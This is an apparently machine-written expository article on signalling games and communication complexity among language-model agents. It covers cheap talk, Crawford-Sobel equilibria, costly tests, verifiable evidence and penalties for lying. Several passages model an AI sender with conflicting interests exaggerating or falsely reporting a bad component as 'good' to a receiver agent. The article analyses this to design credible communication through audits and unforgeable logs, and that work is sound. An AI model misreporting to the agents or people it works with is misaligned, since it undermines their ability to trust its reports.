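# Signalling games and communication complexity in multi-agent AI systems

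## Why is it hard for one agent to tell another what it knows?

Signalling games and communication complexity are two mathematical theories about agents that hold different information and send each other messages. An agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. In recent AI systems it is often a language-model agent, a large language model that acts in some environment and exchanges messages, usually text, with other agents. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces signalling games to Michael Spence's model of workers who acquire education to show employers their ability, and to a biological model of animals that advertise their fitness. Communication complexity belongs to theoretical computer science. *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (Yao, 1979) studies how many bits two people must exchange to compute something that depends on two whole numbers, when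 each person knows only one.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example with two language-model agents. The order agent knows which connector a customer ordered, and the delivery agent knows which connector arrived. Neither can tell alone whether the order was filled correctly, but they can find out by telling each other the connector types. If they share only their estimates of the chance of a match, they may learn nothing. When there are two equally likely types, and the type that arrived is independent of the type ordered, each agent's honest estimate is 50% whichever type it saw.

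These two agents want the same thing and hold one short fact each, so they only have to pick the right thing to send. Communication is often harder. If the delivery agent works for the supplier, who gets paid only if the order passes, the order agent may have no reason to believe its message. Signalling games deal with this problem. Communication complexity deals with message length, which matters if the order runs to thousands of specifications and a complete message may be too long for the time, money or text allowance available.

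### Signalling games

An agent's private information is what it knows and the other agents do not. Game theorists call the content of that information the agent's type, or the state it has observed. A signalling game has two players, an informed sender and an uninformed receiver.

1. A random draw fixes the type t. Both players know the probability π(t) of each type in advance; this is the prior.
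2. The sender observes t. The receiver does not.
3. The sender picks a message m from the messages available.
4. The receiver reads m and forms a belief μ(t | m), the probability it now gives to each type.
5. The receiver takes an action a.
6. The sender gets the payoff u_S(t, m, a) and the receiver gets u_R(t, m, a).

The payoffs depend on the message because some messages take effort or resources to send. In Spence's labour market, the type is the worker's ability, the message is her schooling, which takes effort, and the action is the wage. When messages take no effort or resources to send, commit nobody to anything and cannot be checked, the payoffs depend only on the type t and the action a, and the game is called cheap talk. Most of the text that one language-model agent sends another is cheap talk, unless somebody verifies it or penalises lies.

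To work out what the players will do, theorists look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs for the receiver. Write σ(m | t) for the probability that a sender of type t sends m, and α(a | m) for the probability that the receiver answers m with a. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, sets out three conditions, which in this notation are:

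- If σ(m | t) > 0, then no other message gives type t a higher expected payoff than m, where the expected payoff is Σ_a α(a | m) u_S(t, m, a).
- If α(a | m) > 0, then no other action gives the receiver a higher expected payoff after m than a, where the expected payoff is Σ_t μ(t | m) u_R(t, m, a).
- Beliefs follow Bayes' rule for every message that some type sends: μ(t | m) = σ(m | t) π(t) / Σ_t′ σ(m | t′) π(t′).

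In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the receiver interprets each message by considering which types of sender would send it. Bayes' rule doesn't apply to a message that no type ever sends, because the formula would divide by zero. The receiver may believe anything about the sender after such a message, but it must still act sensibly given that belief.

Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns. In a separating equilibrium, different types of sender send different messages, so the receiver can work out the sender's type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message. In a babbling equilibrium, the sender may vary its messages, but they are unrelated to its type and the receiver ignores them. Many equilibria lie in between, with only some types sharing a message.

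### One component, two kinds of sender

Suppose a component is good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. The sender has inspected it, but the receiver must accept or reject it without inspecting it.

| State and action | Receiver's payoff | Sender with the same interests | Sender that gains from every acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good component, accept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad component, accept | −1 | −1 | 1 |
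| Any component, reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A receiver that believes the component is good with probability p expects to earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 by accepting, so it accepts only if p is at least one half. Without a message, p is 0.4 and accepting would bring −0.2 on average, so the receiver rejects. If it knew the state, it would accept only the good components and earn 0.4 on average, so a truthful report is worth 0.4 to it.

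Suppose the sender has the same interests as the receiver. It sends "good" for a good component and "bad" for a bad one, and the receiver accepts after "good" and rejects after anything else. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief that the component is good is 1 after "good" and 0 after "bad", so its actions are right. The sender has no reason to lie, because it would get 0 instead of 1 by calling a good component bad, and −1 instead of 0 by calling a bad one good. This is a separating equilibrium, in which both players earn 0.4 on average.

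The same two players also have a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender writes "good" every time. The receiver learns nothing, keeps its belief of 0.4 and rejects. If it treats every other message as equally uninformative, it rejects after those too, so the sender gets 0 whatever it writes and cannot gain by telling the truth. Both players get 0 even though their interests are identical. Sobel notes that this can happen in every cheap-talk game.

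Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call babbling absurd when interests agree and the players share a language. In the mathematics, a word means only what the players use it to mean. Their example job applicant, Sally, could say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, and do just as well as she would with plain words, provided the employer knows the code. People, however, start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask "Why would she want me to think that?" Language-model agents also share a language, so the argument plausibly applies to them. But it depends on how speakers behave, because the equilibrium conditions alone do not rule out babbling.

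The truthful equilibrium fails when the sender gains 1 from every acceptance, because a receiver that accepts after "good" gives this sender a reason to write "good" about bad components as well. Lying about only half of the bad components would not be stable either. The receiver's belief after "good" would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, which is high enough to accept. But the sender would then gain more by lying about the other half too, and the belief would fall back to 0.4.

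No cleverer scheme works. This sender's payoff from a message is simply the probability that the receiver accepts after it, whether the component is good or bad. Both types therefore send only messages with the highest acceptance probability on offer; call it h. Suppose h were above zero. The receiver would then sometimes accept after every message in use, which makes sense only if its belief in a good component is at least 0.5 after each of them. But Bayes' rule requires that the beliefs, weighted by how often each message arrives, average out to the prior:

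Σ_m Pr(m) μ(good | m) = 0.4.

Numbers that are all at least 0.5 cannot average 0.4. So h is zero, and the receiver rejects every component whatever the sender writes.

Both sides lose by this. If the sender could make itself honest, 40% of its components would be accepted instead of none. Communication also fails when the receiver accepts everything. With a prior of 0.6, the same argument shows that the receiver does so and earns 0.2, whereas truthful reports would have earned it 0.6. In both cases the receiver acts as it would have with no message. Farrell and Rabin reach the same result in a case where Sally wants the better-paid, demanding job whatever her ability.

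The component game is an extreme case of conflicting interests. When interests conflict only partly, cheap talk can convey some information, and where it fails, costly messages, proof or binding commitments can help. Wolitzky shows that players can reproduce any cheap-talk equilibrium with messages that only name the receiver's response, so any larger vocabulary adds nothing. In the component game, one yes-or-no message would be enough if the receiver could believe it.

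### Bits, protocols and information

A bit is one binary digit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, enough to name any one of a thousand connector types.

A protocol is a rule for who sends which bit when. The agents agree on it in advance, and what an agent sends may depend only on its own input and the messages so far. *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) formally defines a protocol as a binary tree. Each branching point is assigned to one agent and has a function that turns that agent's input into a 0 or a 1, which selects the branch. Each endpoint is labelled with an answer. The height of the tree is the number of bits the agents send in the worst case. The communication complexity of a function is the smallest height of any protocol tree that computes it.

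A protocol from *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) fits the connector problem if there are four types, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The order agent sends the first digit of its label and the delivery agent replies with its own first digit. If the digits differ, the labels don't match and the agents stop after two bits. If the digits agree, the order agent sends its second digit and the delivery agent replies whether the labels match, for a total of four bits. In a simpler protocol, the order agent sends both digits at once and the delivery agent replies yes or no, which always takes three bits. Both protocols average three bits if all pairs of labels are equally likely, but communication complexity is normally measured by the worst case, which is four bits for the first protocol and three for the second.

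Long inputs do not always require long messages. In Yao's example, two people want to know whether the sum of their numbers is odd or even. However large the numbers are, one person only has to tell the other whether their own number is odd, which takes a single bit.

Worst-case counts of this kind don't need probabilities, but signalling games and measurements of information do. A common prior is the assumption that the agents started from the same probabilities before they saw different evidence. In the component game, both start from 0.4. The assumption matters because the sender has to predict how the receiver will react. If the receiver had started from 0.6 without the sender knowing, it would accept by default, and a sender that assumed 0.4 would wrongly predict its reaction.

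Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity X is:

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and the state of the component, with its 40:60 odds, has about 0.97. Some authors use natural logarithms and measure entropy in nats; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

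I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. A truthful report about the component has 0.97 bits of mutual information with its state, and babbling has none.

With these definitions, we can measure how much information the connector agents lost by exchanging percentages. With two equally likely types, whether the connectors match has an entropy of 1 bit. The ordered type alone has zero mutual information with the answer, and so does the delivered type alone, but the two together determine it. Chu and Shen calculate that exchanging perfectly accurate probabilities instead of the types loses log 2 nats, which is the entire bit.

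However, mutual information does not measure how useful a message is. Suppose the sender that gains from every acceptance writes "good" about all good components and two thirds of the bad ones, and "bad" about the rest. The receiver's belief that the component is good is then exactly 0.5 after "good" and 0 after "bad". It may reject in both cases, and if it does, the sender cannot gain by sending a different message, so this is an equilibrium. The messages carry about 0.17 bits of information about the component, but they are useless to the receiver because they never change what it does.

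### What each theory takes for granted

Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, describe two groups of researchers who had mostly ignored each other's problem. Economists who study incentives commonly let agents report everything they know and ask only whether they would report it truthfully. In an auction of 30 objects, a full report would list a value for every possible bundle, more than a billion numbers. Wolitzky notes that theorists of cheap talk, too, usually ask what players could achieve with arbitrary messages, whereas other signalling games have a fixed set of signals. Researchers in communication complexity, by contrast, count every bit and assume honesty. Roughgarden assumes that his two players cooperate fully and agree on a protocol beforehand, so he does not have to consider whether a player would rather send something else.

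Both theories also assume that agents have unlimited computing power. A receiver in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium applies Bayes' rule without error, and the agents in a protocol may compute any function of their inputs, however hard. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) object in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* that a physician and a diagnostic model with different evidence about one patient need a conversation that is short, leads to a good treatment and is computationally feasible.

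A designer cannot always secure honesty first and then reduce the amount of communication. Fadel and Segal show that some goals can be achieved by self-interested agents who communicate at length, and by honest agents who communicate briefly, but not by self-interested agents who must be brief.

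## How much can a message convey when lying is free?

In the component example, the sender wanted the receiver to accept regardless of the truth, and cheap talk achieved nothing. Interests usually overlap more than that. A sender may want a somewhat higher number than the receiver would choose, but still want the number to rise when the facts call for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such a sender can convey the state approximately but never exactly, and that it conveys less as its bias, the gap between the two preferred numbers, grows.

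### Why the sender cannot simply tell the truth

Suppose that a sender knows what share of a computing budget a task needs, and a receiver decides what share to allot. Call the needed share w and the receiver's action a, and let every value of w between 0 and 1 be equally likely. The players' losses are:

- receiver: (a − w)²
- sender: (a − w − b)²

The receiver wants a to equal w, and the sender wants it to equal w + b, where b is a fixed bias that both players know. Each player's loss is the square of the difference between a and the value that player wants, so the receiver does best to choose the average of all the states that could have led to the message it read.

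With a bias of b = 0.04, a sender in state 0.50 wants the receiver to choose 0.54. If the receiver believed every number it read, the sender would write 0.54. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.04, the sender would write 0.58. The same problem arises with any code that reveals every state, because the receiver would always choose a = w and a sender in state 0.50 would gain by sending whatever a sender in state 0.54 sends. This argument works for any b above 0, so full revelation is never an equilibrium of this model.

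The argument works only if the state can vary by tiny amounts, as Wolitzky points out. If the only possible states were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a sender with a bias of 0.04 would tell the truth. Honesty leaves the action 0.04 below the sender's ideal, while the smallest exaggeration puts it 0.06 above.

Rounding a continuous state to the nearest tenth does not have the same effect. A sender in state 0.24 should write "0.2", but its preferred response from the receiver is 0.28, which is closer to 0.3. If the receiver takes the tenths literally, the sender will write "0.3" in every state between 0.21 and 0.31. The receiver should therefore respond to "0.3" with 0.26, which gives the sender a reason to exaggerate further.

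### Intervals that grow by 4b

The sender stops exaggerating when the available actions are so far apart that the next one up would overshoot. It picks the message whose action is closest to w + b, so the states that lead to any one action form an interval. The receiver cannot tell which state in the interval occurred, so it chooses the midpoint.

Now consider a state on the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, the lower of length L₁ and the upper of length L₂. Just below the boundary the sender prefers the lower action, and just above it the sender prefers the upper one. On the boundary itself, the two must be equally good. The lower action lies L₁/2 below the boundary and the upper action L₂/2 above it, while the sender wants an action b above it. The two actions are equally far from what the sender wants if

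L₁/2 + b = L₂/2 − b, which gives L₂ = L₁ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one before. Messages about low states are more precise than messages about high ones, because a sender that wants a high action has less reason to pretend the state is low.

The lengths of all N intervals must add up to 1. If the first has length L₁, the sum is N·L₁ + 2bN(N − 1), so

L₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N.

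This length has to be positive, which requires 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Solving for N, the largest possible number of intervals is the smallest integer not below

−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b).

With a bias of 1/4 or more, the second interval would have to be longer than the first by at least 1, the length of the whole range. Only one interval fits, so the only equilibrium is babbling, even though both players still want a higher action in a higher state.

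Crawford and Sobel prove that equilibria consist of intervals for a much wider class of payoffs and probabilities. The exact figure of 4b is specific to the case with equally likely states and squared losses.

### A bias of 0.04, with numbers

For b = 0.04 the formula gives 3.07, so up to four intervals fit. The first has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each of the others is 0.16 longer than the one before it.

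| States | Length of interval | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

A sender in state 0.50 wants the receiver to choose an action of 0.54. If the sender honestly sends the third message, the receiver chooses 0.345, which is 0.195 too low. If it sends the fourth, the receiver chooses 0.755, which is 0.215 too high. The sender therefore tells the truth, even though 0.345 is far from what either of them would choose if both knew the state.

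Within an interval of length L, the receiver's average squared error is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. The receiver's expected loss is therefore the sum of L³/12 over the four intervals, or about 0.0132. Under babbling, the receiver always chooses 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.0833. Four vague messages thus reduce the expected loss by 84%.

The vagueness also hurts the sender, whose expected loss is the receiver's loss plus b², or about 0.0148. If the sender could commit to revealing the exact truth, its expected loss would be only b², or 0.0016, about a ninth as large.

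The receiver could also do better by letting the sender choose the action. The sender would choose w + b, and the receiver would lose 0.0016 instead of 0.0132. Wolitzky describes the best rule of this kind, which lets the sender choose any action up to 1 − b. But the receiver has to commit to the rule, because the sender's choice usually reveals the state, and the receiver would then want to overrule the sender.

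### The same result in bits

The state determines the message in these equilibria, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the message, which is about 1.53 bits for b = 0.04. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the game to test language models, lists the intervals and losses for several biases. The bit values below follow from those interval lengths.

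| Bias | Most intervals possible | Bits conveyed | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 1.53 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 1.01 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, the sender has to reduce it to about a quarter to convey one more bit.

An honest sender is limited only by the length of its messages. With two bits, it could divide the range into four equal intervals and reduce the receiver's loss to 0.0052, and each further bit would divide the loss by four. The sender with a bias of 0.04 also needs two bits to name one of its four intervals, but the receiver loses 0.0132 because the intervals are unequal. A third bit would not help either of them, because a single message from this sender, however long, cannot credibly convey more than which of the four intervals contains the state.

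### Which equilibrium should we expect?

For any bias below 1/4, the game has more than one equilibrium. If N intervals fit, every smaller number fits too, because 2bN(N − 1) falls as N falls. With a bias of 0.04, the players could use three intervals of about 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, for a loss of 0.0135. They could also use two intervals of 0.42 and 0.58, for a loss of 0.0224, or babble.

For more general payoffs, it is harder to show that every smaller number of intervals is possible, and Wolitzky says Crawford and Sobel's original proof has an error at this step. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, give a counterexample to the faulty reasoning and a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

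Researchers usually use the finest equilibrium, the one with the most intervals, as the benchmark. Crawford and Sobel favor it because both players expect to do best in it before the sender learns the state. With squared losses, the sender's expected loss exceeds the receiver's by b² in every equilibrium, so both players rank the equilibria in the same order.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this reason compelling, because senders in different states disagree about which equilibrium is best. With a bias of 0.04, a sender in state 0.46 wants an action of 0.50, which it gets under babbling, while the finest equilibrium gives it 0.345. Chen and colleagues also object to the common name "most informative equilibrium" for the finest one. The receiver learns whether the state is above 0.42 in the two-interval equilibrium but not in the four-interval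 one, so a receiver whose decision depended on that threshold could prefer the coarser messages.

Standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help when messages are free. These methods restrict what a receiver may believe after a message that no sender was expected to send. But senders can use every free message without changing any outcome, which leaves no unexpected messages.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose their own condition, which is that a sender in the lowest possible state should not wish it could prove its state. With a bias of 0.04, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.04. If it could prove its state, it would get 0, which is 0.04 too low. The four-interval equilibrium gives it 0.005, which is slightly closer, so it would not choose to prove its state. The three-interval equilibrium gives it about 0.087, which is 0.047 too high, so it would rather prove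 its state. Equilibria with fewer intervals are even worse for this sender, so only the four-interval equilibrium meets the condition.

Chen and colleagues derive the condition, which may look arbitrary, from small changes to the game. They either add a slight chance that the sender always tells the truth and that the receiver always believes the message, or slightly reduce the sender's payoff for lying. As these changes shrink to zero, the remaining equilibria satisfy the condition, provided that the sender uses higher messages in higher states and the receiver takes higher actions after higher messages. Wolitzky notes that it is unclear how much either the small changes or this ordering would achieve without the other.

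In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) also assume an agreed order of messages that both players respect. They show that if each player keeps adjusting to the other's latest strategy, as in the example with tenths, the two converge to the finest equilibrium under a technical condition that this model meets. A sender with an upward bias ends up using only the highest messages. For example, with a bias of 0.04 and the eleven messages 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it would use only "0.7" to "1", and "0.7" would mean that the state is below 0.01.

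Both arguments assume that the players share an order of messages. This is reasonable for agents that write ordinary numbers, but less so for learning algorithms that have to develop a code from nothing. The finest equilibrium is still an upper limit without such arguments. Two players may well communicate less than it allows, but no equilibrium in which the sender sends a single message has more intervals.

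### More senders, more dimensions, more rounds

Adding a second sender can make full revelation an equilibrium. Suppose both senders know w and some action is bad for both of them in every state. The receiver can believe the reports if they agree and take the bad action if they differ, so neither sender gains by lying alone. This works as long as some belief about the state would justify the bad action. Wolitzky, who calls this "shooting the senders", doubts that it is robust. If each sender has a small chance of observing a random state instead of the true one, honest reports will sometimes differ. The economist Marco Battaglini showed that when the senders' biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of the one-dimensional model survives such errors.

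The comparison also requires both senders to have the same information. *Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, studies senders who each hold a different but related piece of the information. Such senders convey nothing when there is one receiver, but can convey everything when there are several. The single-receiver result is discouraging for a system in which several biased agents with different evidence report to one coordinator.

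Even a single sender that always wants the same thing can sometimes convey information if it has several dimensions to report on. In an example by the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, which Wolitzky presents, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller gains 1 from any sale. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing, which only the buyer knows. Without communication, the buyer expects each product to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie, since naming either product is equally likely to lead to a sale.

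However, this honesty depends on the seller's indifference. Wolitzky worries that a seller with even a slight private preference between the products would follow that preference instead of the facts. It is therefore unclear how well such equilibria would hold up in practice.

Longer conversations can also help, even when only one side has anything to report. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart studied conversations with no limit on the number of rounds. According to Wolitzky's summary, they show that it is enough to consider conversations that alternate between a message from the informed player and a joint lottery that neither player controls. For instance, both players name a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, and the last two digits of the sum are the result. If one player chooses at random, the other cannot influence the outcome.

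Aumann and Hart's theorem covers games with finitely many states, so it does not apply directly to Crawford and Sobel's model, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, point out. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found a way to use such lotteries in that model. With a bias of 0.1, the best single message divides the range at 0.3 and costs the receiver about 0.0308. In their longer conversation:

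1. The sender says whether w is above 0.2.
2. The two players hold a lottery that succeeds with probability 5/9.
3. If the lottery succeeds and w is above 0.2, the sender also says whether w is above 0.4. If it fails, the conversation ends.

A sender in state 0.2 wants an action of 0.3. If it says the state is low, it gets 0.1 and loses 0.04. If it says the state is high, it gets 0.3 when the lottery succeeds, but 0.6 when the lottery fails, for a loss of 0.09. With a 4/9 chance of failure, the expected loss is again 0.04, so this sender is indifferent, as a boundary sender must be. The risk of getting 0.6 keeps senders in lower states from exaggerating.

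The receiver's loss falls to 0.0300, an improvement of less than 3%, and talk alone cannot reduce it further. Wolitzky reports that for biases below 1/8 this kind of conversation does as well as the best trusted mediator, who hears the sender's message and decides what to pass on. Blume and colleagues show that an unreliable channel, which sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random one, can achieve the same loss with the right error rate. Conversation, mediation and noise can each reduce the loss slightly, but they all leave the receiver far from full information.

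### What the model leaves out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, lying has no direct cost. Many senders do face one, such as the effort of fabricating a story or a trained or moral aversion to lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) finds that these senders can reveal more than cheap talk allows, although they still inflate their reports. A receiver that knows how much they inflate can correct for it.

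The game also ends after one decision, so the sender has no reputation to protect. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Wojciech Olszewski in which the receiver has some information of its own, some senders always tell the truth, and the others want to be seen as honest. If they want this strongly enough, the only equilibrium is one in which the sender reveals everything it knows.

Finally, the receiver cannot check a message. When evidence is verifiable, a sender can withhold it but cannot lie about it, and the receiver can draw conclusions from the sender's silence.

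## What makes a message credible when interests conflict?

As before, 40% of the components in the component game are good, and the receiver gains 1 by accepting a good component and loses 1 by accepting a bad one. The sender gains 1 from every acceptance, so the receiver has no reason to believe it and rejects everything. The sender's messages can become credible if sending a false "good" lowers its payoff more than sending a true one, if it can prove what it found, if someone penalises lies, or if it commits to a reporting rule before inspecting any components.

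### A test that costs more for a bad component

Suppose the sender can put a component through a demanding test and show the receiver that it passed. A good component passes quickly, which lowers the sender's payoff by 0.5. A bad one passes only after many attempts, which lowers the payoff by 1.5. The receiver sees that the component passed but not how much payoff the sender lost.

If the receiver accepts components that passed and rejects the rest, a sender with a good component earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by taking the test and 0 by skipping it. A sender with a bad component would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by taking the test, so it skips it. The receiver can therefore trust a pass, and it earns 0.4 on average, as much as it would with truthful reports. The sender earns 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on average.

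The test works because it costs less for a good component than for a bad one. An acceptance is worth 1 to the sender, so the cost has to be below 1 for a good component and above 1 for a bad one. If the test cost 0.5 for both, a sender with a bad component would gain from taking it whenever a sender with a good one did. If it cost 1.5 for both, no sender would take it.

Spence made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, workers produce either 1 or 2, and y units of education cost the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find the education worthwhile, so any requirement in that range gives an equilibrium. Education does not make anyone more productive in this model, so a higher requirement in that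 range only wastes more effort. If employers can tell two equally able groups apart, they may require 1.1 units from one group and 1.9 from the other, and nothing in the market corrects the difference.

The component game also has an equilibrium in which no sender takes the test. The receiver rejects every component, even one that passed, because it believes only senders with bad components would take the test. Since no sender takes it, neither Bayes' rule nor experience contradicts this belief.

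In 1987 the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, which rules out such beliefs. After an unexpected message, the receiver should assign zero probability to any type that would lose by sending it even with the most favourable response. In the equilibrium without tests, every sender earns 0. A sender with a bad component would get −0.5 at best by taking the test, whereas a sender with a good one could get 0.5. The receiver should therefore conclude that an unexpected pass comes from a good component, and accept it. Senders with good components would then take the test, so this equilibrium fails the criterion. In Spence's example, the criterion leaves only the lowest requirement, y* = 1.

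The criterion does not always lead to testing. If 60% of the components are good, the receiver accepts untested ones and the sender earns 1 every time, so no sender could gain from a test. In another equilibrium, the receiver insists on the test, which raises the receiver's average payoff from 0.2 to 0.6 but lowers the sender's from 1 to 0.3.

Other approaches avoid the question of what an unexpected message means. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list models in which the receiver observes signals with some error, so no signal is completely unexpected, and models in which players learn the meaning of rare signals from experience.

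To signal in this way, an AI agent needs a task that is easier to complete when the agent's claim is true, such as passing tests it has not seen before. A long written justification probably won't work, because a language model can produce one for a bad component about as easily as for a good one. Spence had in mind job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and an agent that runs for only one task is in a similar position.

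### Evidence that the sender can withhold but not forge

Now suppose the sender holds a certificate of the component's true condition, which it can show or withhold but not alter. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of communication in separate papers in 1981. A sender with a good component shows the certificate, so the receiver infers from silence that the component is bad. The receiver therefore accepts all the good components and none of the bad ones, and both players earn 0.4 on average.

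With more than two levels of quality, the same inference applies to each level in turn, starting from the top. Suppose there are five equally common grades, from 1 to 5, and the receiver pays a price equal to the grade it expects. The sender wants the highest possible price.

| Grades that stay silent | Price after silence | Grades that would gain by showing the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
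| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this process unravelling. It happens even when senders can make vague statements. If a sender proves only that its grade is at least 3, the receiver should assume the grade is 3, because a sender with a 4 or a 5 would have proved more.

Disclosure costs can stop unravelling early. Suppose showing the certificate costs 1.2. When all sellers stay silent and the price is 3, only a grade 5 seller gains by disclosing, because 5 − 1.2 = 3.8. The price after silence then falls to 2.5, so a grade 4 seller also gains by disclosing and receives 2.8 after the cost. The price after silence falls again, to 2, but a grade 3 seller would be left with only 1.8 after paying for disclosure. Sellers of grades 1 to 3 therefore stay silent.

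Unravelling also stops when the receiver doubts whether the sender has any evidence. If only half of the senders, chosen at random, have a certificate, a silent sender may be hiding a low grade or have nothing to show. In equilibrium, the price after silence is about 2.57, and senders with certificates for grades 1 and 2 hide them. A sender with a grade 5 component but no certificate also gets 2.57. In the component game, the receiver would reject uncertified good components along with the bad ones.

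For AI agents, the evidence could be a test log that neither agent can alter, or a computation that the receiver can rerun. If the log is automatic, the receiver also knows it exists, so the sender cannot claim to have no evidence.

### Penalties for lying

Many claims fall between cheap talk and proof, because the sender can lie but faces a penalty for it, for instance when an audit exposes the lie. Suppose the sender loses k by reporting a bad component as "good". If k is above 1, the sender never gains by lying, so it is honest.

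If k is 0.6, the sender in equilibrium writes "good" about every good component and two thirds of the bad ones. As before, these reports leave the receiver indifferent between accepting and rejecting after "good", and it now accepts with probability 0.6. A sender with a bad component gains 0.6 on average by lying, which k exactly offsets. The receiver still earns 0 on average, and the sender benefits only when its component is good.

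Other values of k below 1 lead to the same reports, and the receiver accepts after "good" with probability k. Babbling is no longer an equilibrium, however small k is. If the receiver ignored every message, the sender would tell the truth to avoid the penalty, and the receiver would then do better to believe it. But the receiver gains nothing from this until k reaches 1. If an auditor checks one report in ten, k reaches 1 only when the penalty for a discovered lie is at least ten times the value of an acceptance.

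The receiver gains more gradually when the state can take any value, as in the computing-budget example. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a penalty for lying equal to k times the squared distance between the sender's claim and the truth. With a bias of 0.25, cheap talk conveys nothing. With k = 1, the paper's equations imply that the receiver can infer the exact state when it is below about 0.66, even though senders in those states all exaggerate. A sender in state 0.30 claims about 0.52, and the receiver, which expects this, chooses 0.30. If the sender claimed 0.30, the receiver would correct for an exaggeration that wasn't there and choose about 0.13. Senders above 0.66 all claim 1, the highest possible value, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. The receiver's expected loss falls from 0.0833 under cheap talk to about 0.0033.

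Lying costs can also make communication better for the receiver than delegating the decision to the sender. With a bias of 0.04, the receiver does better by delegating than by relying on cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* finds numerically that communication is better than delegation at every bias once k, the intensity of the lying cost, is at least 1/4. Receivers that believe whatever they read have a similar effect to lying costs, because an exaggerated claim may lead them to go further than even the sender wants.

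Penalties work between AI agents only if an auditor can establish the truth afterwards and impose a loss that matters to the sender. A fine may not influence an agent's behaviour if the agent was never trained to preserve its account balance.

### When the literal truth misleads

A true statement can also mislead, unlike those considered so far. Suppose a form asks how many hours a component ran without a fault, and this component ran under an unusually light load. The correct number makes the component seem better than it is.

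Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, model this with a sender that has a private estimate s of the state θ. The literally true report is s + x, where x is an error that comes from the language. The sender knows x and the receiver does not. If P(r) is the receiver's estimate after report r, the sender's payoff is

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ | s])².

The sender wants the receiver's estimate to be high. It incurs a lying penalty, with weight c, for departing from the literal truth, and a deception penalty, with weight e, for leaving the receiver with an estimate that differs from the sender's own. The numbers below come from the paper's formulas for the case in which the sender knows the state exactly and the state and the language error each have variance 1.

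| Lying penalty c | Deception penalty e | Average exaggeration | Receiver's remaining uncertainty (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

A deception penalty gives the sender a reason to correct for the language error, so its reports become more informative. They also become more exaggerated, but the receiver can predict the exaggeration and subtracts it. A higher lying penalty keeps the sender closer to the literal wording, including the error.

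If the deception penalty is fixed, reports become fully informative as the lying penalty shrinks towards zero, but exaggeration and the sender's losses grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel recommend a very high deception penalty and a moderate lying penalty to get almost full information with the smallest loss to the sender. If an enforcer can penalise statements more heavily when they are both untrue and misleading, the sender's loss can fall almost to zero. These results assume normally distributed quantities and reports that depend linearly on what the sender knows, and Bertomeu and Cheynel leave open whether other equilibria would do better.

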